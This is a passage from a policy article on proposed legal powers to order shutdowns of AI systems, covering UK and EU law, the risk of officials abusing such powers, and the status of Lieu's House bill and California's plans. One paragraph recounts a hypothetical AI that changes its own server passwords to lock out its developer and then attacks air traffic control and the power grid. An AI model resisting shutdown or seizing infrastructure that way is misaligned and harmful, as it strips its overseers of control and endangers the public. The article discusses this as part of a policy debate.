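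The British government has refused to create a dedicated power to shut down AI systems, but the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, including disruption to energy or communications. Ministers would have to draft the regulations during the crisis, and a company might not have built the shutdown switch they ordered it to use. The European Commission can already ask a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market and fine it for refusing. This power is better suited to dealing with an unsafe product than to stopping an attack in progress.

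### Can officials be trusted with the switch?

Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The bills answer some of these questions but leave a lot to the judgement of whoever is in office.

Officials could misuse the power to order a shutdown against a company they disliked. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* describes how the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law that the government had previously used against foreign adversaries. A federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. An order to shut down a company's main product could do far more damage than a blacklisting.

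Supporters can reply that the government already improvises, as the June order showed, and that a dedicated law would at least set conditions. Lieu's office describes the use of export law as awkward. The bill would also require a report to Congress and provide a way to go to court. But the Secretary who decides that an incident has occurred would also decide the first appeal, and the phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended" could cover minor misbehaviour. California's plan would be harder to abuse because it has a higher standard of evidence and offers the chance of a quick injunction.

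A false alarm could be expensive even if everyone acted honestly. Under Lieu's bill, a company that appealed just before the deadline might wait a week for the Secretary's answer while its service stayed off. A narrower order would reduce the cost. If one customer's agent was misbehaving, officials could order the company to suspend only that account.

A shutdown would also hurt businesses that depend on the model, a concern that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises. The bill would require the department to consider whether its rules could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move customers to a backup or an older version. Allowing such a move is sensible, as long as the older version doesn't have the same fault.

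In 2024, Slashdot relayed a warning that criminals might attack the off switch in a proposal for expiring chip licences. Lieu's bill would instead require companies to be able to stop software on systems they already run, without adding anything to the chips. An intruder with enough control of those systems could stop the software anyway. Companies would still need a reliable way to verify that a shutdown order was genuine, because a forged one could shut down a model that millions of people use.

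The opposite danger is that the switch fails. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imaginary AI system that attacks air traffic control and the electricity grid after changing the passwords on its own servers. Ordering the developer to shut the system down would achieve nothing if the developer was locked out. This supports having a physical switch that the software can't override, but Lieu's bill doesn't specifically require one.

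Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that controls will help the industry: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." Customers may well prefer an agent that its developer can reliably stop. But if that commercial advantage were large enough, companies would build good shutdown switches without a law, and the law would matter mainly for companies that didn't.

### The bills in December 2026

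Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reports. It has gained supporters from both parties, including the Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna, but PolicyRisk lists no recorded votes on it. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, he would have to introduce the bill again.

He would then be in a stronger position. Democrats won both chambers in November and have chosen Lieu to chair their House caucus, while Moran will help lead a new AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats would still need many Republican votes to override a presidential veto, and Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI development as a "conspiracy".

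California may act sooner. Newsom said on 1 December that he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for laws that haven't passed yet, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, who takes office on 4 January, has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law. The new Legislature meets briefly on 7 December and then breaks until 4 January, so an expert quoted in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) thinks a special session before then is unlikely.

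Congress could still override parts of whatever California passes. In its original form, the FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill on oversight of advanced AI, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, now proposes to let states keep stricter rules, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed.
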